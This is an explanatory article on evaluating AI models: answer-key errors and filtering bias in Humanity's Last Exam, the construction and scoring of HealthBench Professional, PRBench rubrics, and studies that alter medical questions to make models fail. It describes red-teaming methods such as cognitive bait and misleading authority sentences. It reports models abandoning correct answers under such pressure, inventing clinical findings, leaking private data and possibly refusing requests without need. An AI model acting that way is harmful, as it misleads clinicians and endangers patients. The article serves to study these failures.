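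In their *Nature* paper, the organisers give several reasons why an outside audit might overcount errors. A single reviewer may not know of a decades-old paper that settles the question. If the organisers had counted a question as faulty whenever one expert dissented, their own error rate would have risen from 18% to 25%. Some answers come from a contributor's hands-on experiments, which the literature may not cover. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the options, while outside reviewers looked for an answer that was right regardless of the options.

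The point about single reviewers is persuasive and accounts for more than half of the gap between the two estimates. The point about hands-on experiments is weaker, because HLE's rules required answers that specialists would accept. If outside specialists cannot check an answer, they also cannot tell whether a model that disagrees with it is wrong.

Even the organisers' lower estimate is a serious problem for the test, because the best model they tested for the original release scored only 8.5%. If the estimate is right, experts disputed the answers to more questions than that model answered correctly.

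Physicists have found a similar rate of errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, closely reviewed 99 HLE questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible official answers. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue required the solver to assume a maximum number of loading cycles. The official answer assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice. A model that chose one million would have been marked wrong because the question did not state this constraint.

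### Correcting the exam

After the release, the organisers offered rewards to people who reported errors. They also looked for questions that models could answer only with a search tool, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. They have announced HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to update regularly with corrections and new questions. FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions it had vetted.

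Zhai and colleagues, at Alibaba and its Qwen model team, tried to correct the whole exam. Outside specialists checked each question, answer and solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times, which helped to identify questions where their answers differed sharply from the official one. The team's experts then accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes. For those that looked repairable, two independent groups of specialists proposed corrections, and the team's experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, often because checking them would need rare expertise or because experts disagreed.

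Not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong answer keys, because some revisions changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores. The models' results allow a better estimate of how many questions were faulty. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 percentage points on questions whose wording or answer the team had changed, and by 9.95 points on the whole text-only exam. If the entire gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 26% of that exam. The results for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 imply the same share. This is consistent with the organisers' 15.4%, because the 26% includes questions with faulty wording as well as those with wrong answers.

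The models had matched the original answers on 8% to 20% of the changed questions, so faulty questions do not always count as failures. The 100-question example assumes they always do, which is somewhat too strong but close enough to show how the errors accumulate.

The corrected scores have their own bias because models helped to identify suspect questions. The team was more likely to examine a wrong answer key if the models disagreed with it than if they happened to match it, which could make the corrected scores slightly too high. However, human experts made the final decisions, and the correction did not favour Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max, which gained 8.2 points on the full text-only exam, less than GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2.

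The corrections also weaken another early HLE finding, that models were often confident and wrong. The exam asks models to state their confidence, and the organisers used calibration error to measure the gap between that confidence and actual accuracy. A model with zero error would, for example, be right on 80% of the questions where it claims 80% confidence. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28%, so part of its apparent overconfidence was justified confidence in answers that the key had wrongly rejected. Its error on the full text-only exam was still 36% after the corrections, so some of the overconfidence was real.

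### Why the filter lowers some models' scores

Keeping only the questions that models failed would distort comparisons even if every answer key were correct. Suppose models A and B each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and which questions A knows is independent of which B knows. If a tester keeps the 40 questions that A failed, A will score close to zero on them. B will answer about 24 of them (60%) correctly, so it will look far better than A even though the two models are equally capable.

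In practice the gap is smaller, because models learn from similar text and tend to miss many of the same questions. The models in HLE's filter also scored above zero on the final exam. Chance explains much of this, since a model that answers a question correctly half the time may miss it during filtering and get it right later.

The organisers acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. They chose not to filter the questions more aggressively, and they warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

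It is unclear how much the filter lowered these models' scores. DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the filter, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, well within the margin of error of the 8.0% that o1, which was used, scored on the full exam. Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out after the exam, scored only 7.8%, so being outside the filter did not guarantee a high score. A cleaner test would compare the same models on a random sample of submissions from before the filter. Without that comparison, it is safest not to use HLE to rank a model used in the filter against one that was not. The same applies to HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark that involves selection against OpenAI's models.

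### How far scores have risen

Every model in the first paper scored below 10%. The table gives later results on the 2,500-question version. The first eight rows come from the organisers' *Nature* paper, and the last three from Zhai and colleagues, who tested only the questions without images.

| Model | In the filter? | Original exam (%) | Corrected exam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7 | – |
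| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6 | – |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 (text only) | No | 8.5 | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 7.8 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6 | – |
| GPT-5 | No | 25.3 | – |
| GPT-5.2 (text only) | No | 33.4 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (text only) | No | 39.0 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (text only) | No | 40.4 | 48.2 |

Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer on reasoning, also scored below 50% as of early 2026. Models released since then may well have scored higher.

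Most of this rise probably reflects real improvement. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about three times as high as Claude 4 Sonnet, although none of the three was used to filter the questions. Wrong answer keys cannot explain the rise either, since they lower scores. In Zhai and colleagues' results, correcting the keys raised each model's score by 7.8 to 11.5 points and did not change the models' ranking.

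The organisers chose the questions partly because GPT-4o failed them, so the rise in score from GPT-4o to GPT-5 still somewhat exaggerates the progress. Newer models may also have seen the public questions during training, so the organisers list models released after the exam separately. The work on AdvancedIF, a test of instruction-following, directly examines the separate question of whether training on failed items makes a model better at new tasks.

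A high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on questions with short, checkable answers. The organisers point out that it would not by itself show that a model can do research independently, which involves choosing questions and working on problems with no known answer. If the official answers to 15.4% of the questions are wrong, a model that answered everything correctly would score about 85% on the original exam. A model that scored much higher would have to reproduce some of the errors in the answer key, and memorisation would be a likely explanation.

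## HealthBench Professional: physicians who try to make a model fail

Humanity's Last Exam excludes most professional work because its questions need a single short answer. HealthBench Professional tests the kind of writing that the exam leaves out. OpenAI released it in April 2026 with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of its chatbot for doctors, pharmacists and some other medical workers in the US. The benchmark contains 525 conversations between a clinician and a model. The tested model writes the next reply in each one and is scored with a rubric that physicians developed for that case (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

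HealthBench Professional builds on HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors contributed to the original 5,000 conversations. Many of those conversations involved patients, but the newer benchmark covers only clinicians' work. OpenAI divides that work into consultations about care, writing and documentation, and medical research.

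### Ordinary use and deliberate red-teaming

In about two-thirds of the conversations, physicians used a model in good faith, as they might at work. In the other third, they tried to find problems with OpenAI's models, according to the company's announcement, which the website traeai reposted.

Ordinary use alone would produce few failures. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that before the product launched, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. About 28 responses did not get that rating, so a random sample of 525 would contain about two, too few to compare models or learn what kinds of mistakes they make. "Safe and accurate" is also a lower standard than a rubric, because an answer can be both and still leave out something the doctor needed.

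Good-faith conversations can help estimate how often a clinician will get a poor answer. Red-team conversations are better at revealing which mistakes are possible, but they can't be used to estimate how often mistakes happen, because the physician chose the topic and wording to make the model fail. An average over both kinds can hide a large difference. If a third of the items are red-team items, a model that scores 48 on both kinds gets the same overall score as one that scores 57 on the good-faith items and 30 on the red-team items. The second model would be more useful in ordinary use but would fail much more easily when someone tries to make it fail. OpenAI's launch chart gives only overall scores, so readers can't tell which of these patterns a model fits.

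*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) avoided the problem by excluding red-team items as "a different construct", meaning that they measure a different ability. It used about a hundred orthopaedic conversations from HealthBench and HealthBench Professional to study what happens when a prompt assigns the model the right or wrong medical specialty. Excluding the red-team items made sense for that question, but a developer looking for weaknesses would want to keep them and report their scores separately.

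### From a conversation to a test item

In an invented example of a red-team item, a family doctor asks a model to adjust the treatment of a 34-year-old woman whose blood pressure remains high on lisinopril. The model suggests a higher dose. The doctor then mentions that the patient is ten weeks pregnant and asks for a revised plan. Lisinopril can harm a fetus, so the earlier advice no longer holds. The doctor wants to see whether the model will withdraw that advice or keep building on it.

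Each test item ends with the doctor's last message, and the tested model writes the reply. Many items have only one message from the doctor, but *MDIA* (2026), a study that ran its own diagnostic system on the benchmark, counted 115 of 525 items (22%) with a second message that refines the question.

Physicians then turn their view of a good reply into a rubric. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of OpenAI's paper, describes three phases of review in which at least three physicians adjudicate every example. In the lisinopril case, they might have to decide whether a good reply must name a replacement drug or can just stop the old one. Having several reviewers matters because a rubric written by one doctor could reward that doctor's habits.

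According to *MDIA*, OpenAI started with 15,079 conversations and kept 525 for the benchmark. The company used stratified sampling, dividing the candidates into groups and drawing a chosen number from each. This let it include more of the conversations that its own models had handled badly.

### How an answer earns and loses points

Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. A positive criterion describes something the reply should contain, and a negative one describes something it should not. Here is a possible rubric for the lisinopril case:

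| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the doctor to stop lisinopril | +10 |
| Names an alternative that doctors use in pregnancy, such as labetalol | +6 |
| Recommends a prompt review by an obstetrician | +4 |
| States that lisinopril is safe to continue | −10 |

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark for law and finance, set out the formula that they took over from the original HealthBench. If $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $I_i$ is 1 when the reply matches that criterion and 0 when it doesn't, the score out of 100 is

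$$s = 100\times\frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}.$$

The denominator is the most points a reply can earn, here 20. A reply that advises stopping lisinopril and suggests labetalol but omits the obstetrician scores 16/20, or 80. A reply that recommends the obstetrician but advises continuing lisinopril earns 4 points and loses 10, so it scores −6/20, or −30. OpenAI doesn't raise negative scores to zero, so a harmful reply lowers a model's average more than an empty one does.

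These scores use points, so physicians can make one error count more than another. The criterion pass rate used for the pharmacist's handover note counted an invented blood level and a misplaced bed number equally. However, a points-based score of 50 is harder to interpret, because a reply can get it by omitting half of what it needed or by including nearly everything and adding one serious mistake.

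A model judge, GPT-5.4, decides which criteria each reply matches. Long replies have an advantage under this system because a model that mentions every possible test and drug will match more of the positive criteria. OpenAI therefore subtracts points for length. OpenMFM gives the rate as 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, or roughly 300 words. OpenAI's own later releases confirm the adjustment but don't state the rate, so the figure rests on OpenMFM's reading of the paper. By this rule, a 4,000-character reply loses

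$$1.47\times\frac{4{,}000-2{,}000}{500}=5.88\text{ points},$$

and the reply that scored 80 would drop to about 74.

This penalty discourages padding but does little to discourage useful detail. In the lisinopril case, one sentence recommending an obstetrician adds 20 points to the score, while its length subtracts at most a fraction of a point. Even if the rubric were worth 150 points in total, meeting a minor 3-point criterion would add 2 points to the score, enough to offset the penalty for about 680 extra characters. A model that predicts well what physicians want can therefore write long responses and still score well. The penalty mostly lowers the scores of models that write at length about things the rubric doesn't mention.

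The length adjustment can still noticeably change the final score. LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists a raw score of 62.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, whose replies averaged 3,618 characters. At OpenMFM's rate, that average length would lower the score by 4.8 points, to about 57.6. Anyone comparing two models needs to know whether both scores include this adjustment.

### What the models scored

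At the launch, OpenAI published these overall scores, as The Decoder reported:

| Respondent | Developer | Overall score, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | OpenAI | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 47.0 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 45.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 43.8 |
| Physicians | – | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 36.1 |

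The top two rows use the same underlying model. ChatGPT for Clinicians adds a search of medical literature with citations, which may account for some of the 10.9-point difference. The Decoder says it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark. Plain GPT-5.4 is the fairer entry to compare with other companies' models, and it led Claude Opus 4.7 by only 1.1 points. With 525 items, that is weak evidence of a real difference. For example, if a model's scores on single items typically vary by 35 points around its average, the margin of error on that average is about 3 points either way.

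By September 2026, several models had passed 60. The following length-adjusted scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a newer model:

| Model | Length-adjusted score, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 |

OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused a request, OpenAI substituted a reply from Claude Opus 5. This makes the score a better measure of the model's medical knowledge, but it leaves out the refusals a doctor using Fable 5.1 alone would have met, including any that were unwarranted.

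Some of the rise since April could come from memorisation, because OpenAI has made the dataset public.

AnotherWrapper's *HealthBench Professional* leaderboard, updated in October 2026, ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first at 69.2 and lists Claude Fable 5 at 66 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 64.2. Its score for Fable 5 is 5.1 points above OpenAI's figure for the same model. According to LLM Reference, OpenAI's scores are not comparable with those in Anthropic's own reports, and a leaderboard that collects published figures can easily mix the two. The length penalty could explain the whole discrepancy if Fable 5's replies averaged about 3,700 characters, close to the average for GPT-5.6 Terra, but so could a different judge or different settings. In either case, the scoring method can change a model's score by about 5 points. That is as large as the gap between Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, so the leaderboard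 doesn't establish which of them is better.

### The effect of selecting against OpenAI's models

According to its announcement, OpenAI selected for the conversations that were most difficult for its models "by a factor of 3.5x". Suppose hard conversations made up 10% of the candidates and, after a 3.5-fold enrichment, 35% of the benchmark. A model that scores 30 on the hard conversations and 70 on the rest would average 66 on the candidates and 56 on the benchmark, so the selection alone would lower its score by 10 points.

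This selection is milder than the filter in Humanity's Last Exam because HealthBench Professional keeps some easier conversations. Faulty rubrics therefore have less of an advantage in being selected, and a model's score doesn't start near zero. The selection can still favour faulty rubrics and lower the scores of the models used for it.

Two steps in building the test put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. The red-teaming physicians were looking for faults in those models, and the company then favoured the conversations that its models had handled worst. OpenAI's models still led the launch results, so the selection can't explain their lead and may have reduced it.

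Other features of the benchmark could work in OpenAI's favour, though. OpenAI decided what the test should cover, and its own model marks the answers. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) also describes a network of more than 260 physicians whose feedback becomes rubrics and helps to improve its models' health responses. If those physicians share a view of what a good reply looks like, OpenAI's models may have learned that view before being tested. A rival model could lose points for an equally safe answer in a different style. The overall scores don't show whether these advantages outweigh the effect of the selection.

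The enrichment also means that GPT-5.4's score of 48 is not an estimate of how well it does in a clinic. A researcher who knew how common each kind of conversation was among the candidates could reweight the results, but the new score would still describe only those candidates, many of which came from physicians trying to cause failures.

### What the physician baseline establishes

The physicians who provided the comparison answered tasks in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access. The selection of tasks also favoured them, because OpenAI chose conversations that were hard for its models but not necessarily hard for people. The physicians still scored 43.7, which was 4.4 points below plain GPT-5.4.

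This doesn't mean GPT-5.4 is a better doctor. The task was to write a chat reply, and The Decoder pointed out in its report on the original HealthBench that doctors don't normally write such replies. A doctor might tell a colleague to stop the lisinopril, start labetalol and call back with any problems. That could be excellent advice, but it would miss the points for mentioning an obstetric review, which both doctors took for granted. The benchmark also supplies the facts of each case in writing, whereas much of a doctor's skill lies in examining the patient and finding out what nobody has mentioned.

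Physicians may have scored low because they left out things that matter, in which case a model that supplies them would be valuable. Or the rubrics may require more than a competent doctor would put in a reply. Average scores can't show which explanation is right, but a specialist could find out by reading the physicians' answers and marking which of the missing points would have affected a patient.

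In June 2026, OpenAI reported another comparison, which used neither the rubric nor a model judge. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then reviewed 3,500 replies from people and models. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians who wrote replies on every quality assessed, including accuracy and completeness. The physicians' replies more often missed warning signs or failed to ask for necessary information.

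This makes it less likely that GPT-5.4's advantage on HealthBench Professional comes only from a lenient judge or from rubrics that reward long lists. It is not a direct replication, because the conversations were different and OpenAI conducted both studies. It also concerns written replies, so it does not settle whether the model has clinical skill.

OpenAI says the tool should support clinicians instead of replacing them, so the more useful comparison is between a doctor working alone and a doctor working with the model. The original HealthBench made a similar comparison. In late 2024, physicians who could see and edit replies from the models then available improved those replies, while physicians working unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, newer models' unedited replies were outscoring the physicians' responses.

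### PRBench: the same method in law and finance

Akyürek and colleagues, at Scale AI, applied HealthBench-style rubrics to 500 legal and 600 financial tasks. They recruited 182 professionals to write the tasks. Legal writers needed a law degree, and financial writers needed a master's degree, a chartered analyst's qualification or at least six years of experience. Each contributed questions that people in the field would care about or that clients had asked them. About 30% of the tasks have several turns of conversation.

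The professionals were not trying to break a particular model. Akyürek and colleagues discouraged exam-style questions and asked for problems that needed analysis or interpretation, such as whether to settle a dispute or how a bank should keep enough cash during a market shock. They also encouraged them to hint at the relevant country or state, because the right legal answer can depend on the location. A lawyer would notice this unstated constraint at once. The tasks cover 114 countries and territories.

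Each rubric has between 10 and 30 criteria, again worth from −10 to +10 points. A negative criterion can penalize an answer for including irrelevant material, such as a section of US tax law that has nothing to do with the case. Such criteria partly offset the benefit of mentioning everything, as HealthBench Professional's length penalty is also meant to do. PRBench has no length penalty, but its finance results show why one might help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, had similar scores, but Claude's answers were substantially longer, so a penalty would have put Kimi ahead.

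PRBench also has a Hard subset, but it was selected differently from OpenAI's. It contains the half of the tasks with the lowest average scores across all 20 models in the study, 250 legal and 300 financial. No single company's models determined the selection, so the disadvantage is spread more evenly. A model with unusual strengths still benefits, because tasks that most other models fail are more likely to be in the subset.

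The easier tasks are public too, so readers can see how much the selection lowers scores. The best score in finance was 51 out of 100 on the full set and 39 on the Hard subset. In law, it fell from 50 to 37. Someone who saw only the Hard scores might greatly underestimate how well the best models do on the full set of tasks the experts wrote.

Models did better at following instructions and giving practical advice than at legal or financial accuracy and showing how they reached a conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro was outside the top four overall but did very well at following instructions, so a test of constraints alone would have overstated its overall performance. The averages also hid gaps in particular specialties. On criteria about advanced corporate and international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 only 0.16.

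Web search did not reliably help the models. On the hard legal tasks, it raised o3's score from 35.2 to 39.8 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 29.7 to 25.5. Akyürek and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to models relying on search results instead of writing a coherent answer. They ran this comparison only once, but it is a reason not to assume that search explains all of ChatGPT for Clinicians' advantage over plain GPT-5.4.

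Their paper also identifies a weakness in the scoring formula. Suppose a legal rubric awards 10 points for naming the right court and subtracts 10 for giving a wrong deadline. An answer with the right court and the wrong deadline scores 0 out of 10. If the author instead awards 10 points for avoiding a wrong deadline, the same answer gets 10 out of 20, or 50%. The requirement is identical, but the wording has changed the score by 50 points. For comparisons between categories of criteria, Akyürek and colleagues use a version that measures how far an answer is from the lowest possible score:

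$$\tilde{s}=100\times\frac{\text{points earned}-\text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible}-\text{lowest possible}}.$$

In the first wording, the lowest possible total is −10 and the highest is 10, so the answer scores (0 + 10)/20, or 50%, the same as in the second. The headline scores still use the original formula, so a model that scored 48 on both HealthBench Professional and PRBench would not necessarily be equally good at medicine and law, even if the tasks were equally hard.

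### Do experts agree on the rubrics and the marks?

Akyürek and colleagues checked PRBench's rubrics by asking experts who had not written the task whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed. These experts agreed 93.9% of the time. Tasks have 17.6 criteria on average, so another expert would dispute about one criterion in a typical task.

This check is good at finding criteria that don't belong but less suited to finding missing ones, because each expert judged an existing list instead of writing a new one. Two lawyers might both accept every line of a rubric, yet each might have written a quite different one on their own. An answer that raises an important point the rubric's author overlooked would get no credit for it.

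Experts can also accept a criterion but disagree on whether an answer meets it. For 101 tasks, pairs of experts marked answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their agreement was 0.589 on Cohen's $\kappa$ (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, agreed with the experts at 0.605 and 0.603, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.535. The study used o4-mini as its judge because it was cheaper. The result supports using a model to save the experts' time, but matching the experts' level of agreement is a modest achievement because they often disagreed with each other.

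Experts can agree much more closely than this. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) collected 80 tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting for *ProfBench*, and had two more specialists re-mark 1,127 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. Agreement was 0.912 on Fleiss' $\kappa$, a related measure for more than two markers. This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the fields and statistics differ, but more careful criteria may have contributed to the higher agreement. Each task took 10 to 20 hours, and reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Many of the criteria ask whether an answer states one specific fact, which leaves little room for interpretation.

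Wang and colleagues also measured whether judges favour particular models, a concern for HealthBench Professional because GPT-5.4 marks its own answers there. For each of three models, they subtracted the share of criteria that human experts passed from the share that the judge passed. The judge's bias is the gap between the highest and lowest of these differences. For example, if the highest is +3 percentage points and the lowest is -1, the bias is 4 points.

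Letting judges reason for longer generally brought their marks closer to those given by humans, but it also tended to increase their bias towards answers from OpenAI's o3. Wang and colleagues kept the bias across the three models to 1 point or less by choosing the judging method carefully. A 1-point bias would not explain most of the gaps on HealthBench Professional, but it could explain nearly all of GPT-5.4's 1.1-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7.

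## Medical questions altered after a model had answered them correctly

When a model badly answers a hard case that a physician wrote for HealthBench Professional, the model may lack the medical knowledge, or something in the wording may have misled it. The answer alone doesn't show which. To try to separate these causes, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, took questions that a model had already answered correctly, changed them by stated rules and asked again.

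The typical model then failed on 94% of the questions. Real weaknesses account for part of that figure, but the test also allowed up to five attempts at each question, and some alterations produced a different question. When *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) made a single change to each question, commercial models from 2026 abandoned 36% to 65% of their correct answers.

### The six alterations

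The main questions came from MedQA, a multiple-choice set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. An invented question can illustrate what each alteration does. It describes a sailor who has bleeding gums and has eaten no fresh food for months, and asks which vitamin deficiency is most likely. The options are vitamins A, B12, C, D and K, and the correct answer is vitamin C.

| Tool | Change to the question | Correct answer afterwards |
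|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | Replaces "vitamin C" with "None of the options are correct" | The replacement |
| Question inversion | Asks which deficiencies are *not* the most likely | A, B12, D and K |
| Choice expansion | Adds plausible wrong options, for a total of eight or nine | C |
| Narrative distraction | Adds an irrelevant remark, such as that the sailor's aunt takes vitamin D | C |
| Cognitive bait | Adds sentences in favour of a wrong answer, such as "Most of your colleagues think it is vitamin K" | C |
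| Physiological impossibility | Changes a measurement to an impossible value, such as a temperature of 48°C, and adds an option saying that the text contains false information | The new option |

Cognitive bait leaves the medical problem unchanged, so a model that switches to vitamin K has changed its answer because of an irrelevant opinion. The inverted question needs the same knowledge, but the model must list four vitamins instead of naming one, and listing only three counts as wrong.

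Pan and colleagues think cognitive bait and impossible values resemble real events, because patients repeat misinformation and staff make typing errors. They describe answer negation, question inversion and choice expansion as stress tests that are rarely like clinical work.

### How the testing agent chooses its alterations

The researchers tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The median score was 86% under MedQA's usual instruction that only one option is correct. Telling the models that more than one option could be correct lowered the median to 80%. The researchers kept this second instruction for the rest of the test. For each model, they sampled 100 questions it had answered correctly.

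An agent built on o3 then tried to make the model fail. Its instructions give it the persona of an expert in testing medical question-answering, but it can use only the six tools. In each round, it reads the model's earlier answers, picks one or more tools and avoids combinations that have already failed. It starts with one or two tools and can combine more after the third round. It always alters the original question, so changes don't carry over between rounds. The agent stops at the first wrong answer or after five rounds.

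One question asked why a man who had recovered from gonorrhoea could catch it again. Claude Sonnet 4 answered four altered versions correctly. In the fifth, the agent added a remark about a puppy's vaccinations and asked which explanations were *not* the best. Claude chose three of the four correct options, leaving out "lack of necessary vaccination". The study counts this as a failure, the same as getting the first altered version completely wrong.

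Even o4-mini, the most robust model, failed on 69% of its questions. The average was 86.7% for proprietary models and 98% for open ones.

### What the comparison can and can't explain

When a model fails a new hard question, the cause may be missing knowledge, a misread case description or a wrong answer key. A correct answer to the original question makes all of these less likely. If the model then fails after someone adds one sentence to the question, a developer can start by examining that sentence.

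This reasoning works best for choice expansion, narrative distraction and cognitive bait, which leave the correct answer alone. The other three tools set a new task. Question inversion was the most effective tool on MedQA, with an average failure rate of 60%. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that models match surface patterns instead of reasoning. But a model with the medical knowledge could still select the wrong number of options. The test can't distinguish these explanations well, because the models had to reply with letters only.

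The new instruction also makes the results harder to interpret. Scores for Gemma 3, MedGemma and Llama 4 Scout fell by more than 35% when the prompt allowed several correct answers. If their starting questions came from the round with the original instruction, as the paper's description suggests, the models might have missed about a third of those questions without any of the six tools.

Repeated attempts raise the failure rate further. A model with an independent 43% chance of failing each altered version would fail at least once on 94% of questions within five rounds. The 94% therefore measures how often repeated attempts produce a failure, not how often a doctor would encounter one.

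Starting only from correct answers also exaggerates fragility because some of those answers are correct by chance. A model that reliably answered 82.5% of the questions and picked at random from five options on the rest would score 86%, and about 4% of its correct answers would be due to chance. That share is too small to explain much of the MedQA result, but it is larger for weaker models.

Because the test starts from correct answers, it also counts only changes for the worse. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave models a supporting sentence for every option, true for the correct one and false for the others. The models abandoned 18.7% of their correct answers, but overall accuracy fell only from 71.1% to 70.5% because they corrected roughly as many wrong ones. A count of lost answers alone would not have included these corrections, although the true sentence made them easier.

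### Checking the altered questions

An alteration can also accidentally make the official answer wrong. Two board-certified physicians reviewed 100 altered MedQA questions from each of three tools. They accepted 97% of the questions with impossible values, 96% of the inverted questions and 86% of those with extra options. The 86% figure is a concern because searching for questions that models fail, like the difficulty filter in Humanity's Last Exam, tends to select faulty questions.

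Pan and colleagues treat answer negation as effectively always valid because a fixed rule produces it. That is debatable when a question asks for the *most likely* option. With vitamin C removed from the options in the sailor's question, a reader could reasonably choose vitamin K as the best remaining one.

### The open-ended test on HealthBench

The researchers sampled 200 cases from the original HealthBench to test whether the failures were limited to exam questions. Two physicians removed criteria that had no clear pass or fail, such as conciseness. Eight cases lost all their criteria, leaving 192. The best model, o3, scored 42% on the unaltered cases, and the six best models went on to the next stage.

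Narrative distraction, cognitive bait and physiological impossibility were the only tools that suited open-ended prompts. The agent picked a criterion that the model's first answer had satisfied, then rewrote the prompt once to make the next answer violate it. All six models had failure rates above 70%, and the average was 76%. The differences between the models' rates were not statistically significant.

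Invalid prompts and marking errors can't explain most of the failures. Two physicians reviewed 300 of the altered prompts and judged 92% of those made with cognitive bait to be valid, and 97% of those made with each of the other tools. Even if every invalid prompt caused a failure, invalid prompts would account for at most 8 of the 76 percentage points. The model judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the physicians' final verdict on 189 of 197 items (95.9%).

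A correct first answer may not show that the model had the relevant fact right. In one case, the user's message gave only a daily dose of insulin glargine, a long-acting insulin. Gemini 2.5 Flash met a criterion that it not say patients can split the dose, but only because the subject hadn't come up. In the altered message, the user said that an endocrinologist recommended splitting the dose and asked why this works well. Gemini agreed and explained the supposed benefits. It may have deferred to the specialist, or it may have approved of splitting even without the specialist's recommendation. A third version that neutrally asked whether to split the dose would help distinguish these explanations.

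The impossible values raise a similar problem because the researchers added a criterion that requires the model to question them. When a message about a breast abscess gave the patient's temperature as 48°C, o3 offered detailed treatment advice and never mentioned the temperature. Developers should know about this failure, but the original case had not tested whether o3 checks for such errors.

Another failure by o3 is easier to interpret. The user asked it to turn brief facts about a child's earache into a standard clinical note, and the first note added almost nothing. After the user mentioned a neighbour's nephew with a worse infection, o3 added a bulging eardrum and other findings that nobody had supplied. Running the unaltered prompt several times would show how often o3 invents findings without the alteration. The researchers repeated the full test three times on three models, and the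 failure rates stayed fairly stable, but this doesn't establish that the alteration caused each failure.

### The study's other audits

The same team tested 15 models for privacy, bias and false statements. For privacy, they wrote 81 requests that would breach US or European rules if a model complied. The models leaked information in 86% of cases on average, and in 67% when the prompt told them to follow privacy law. Disguising the requests produced more leaks, and even the most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4, leaked in 73% of cases by the end.

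The bias audit used 415 clinical questions. Adding a sentence that appealed to a common bias, such as deference to a senior doctor, changed the models' answers in 81% of cases. Changing the patient's identity, way of speaking or emotional tone each changed the answers in about 24% of cases. The researchers asked the models each version five times and compared the majority answers, so chance had less effect than in the robustness test, which used single tries. They had deliberately limited the clinical detail, so a changed answer was not necessarily worse.

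The test for false statements used 131 prompts that had already caused GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to make errors, so the prompts were clearly selected for difficulty. The reported average is errors in 74% of answers, but the separate averages for proprietary models (62.6%) and open models (72.5%) imply about 67%. The automatic detector was right on 82% of a labelled set.

### Results on 2026 models

Zhou and colleagues ran a simpler test on 10,932 medical questions. They added one false sentence supporting a wrong option and gave each model one attempt per question. Across 11 model configurations, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the models missed 51.5% of the questions they had originally answered correctly. That share was 36.1% for GPT-5.4 and 39.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both at a medium level of reasoning. It was 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at a high level, although that model had the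 highest score on the original questions.

A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 of the altered questions and found that the original answer was still correct for 84.3% of them. If the same share holds for the whole test and the models failed every faulty question, they still abandoned about 42% of their correct answers to valid questions.

Models abandoned 69.5% of their correct answers when the false sentence seemed to come from an authority, such as a clinical guideline, but only 18.5% when it seemed to come from the patient.

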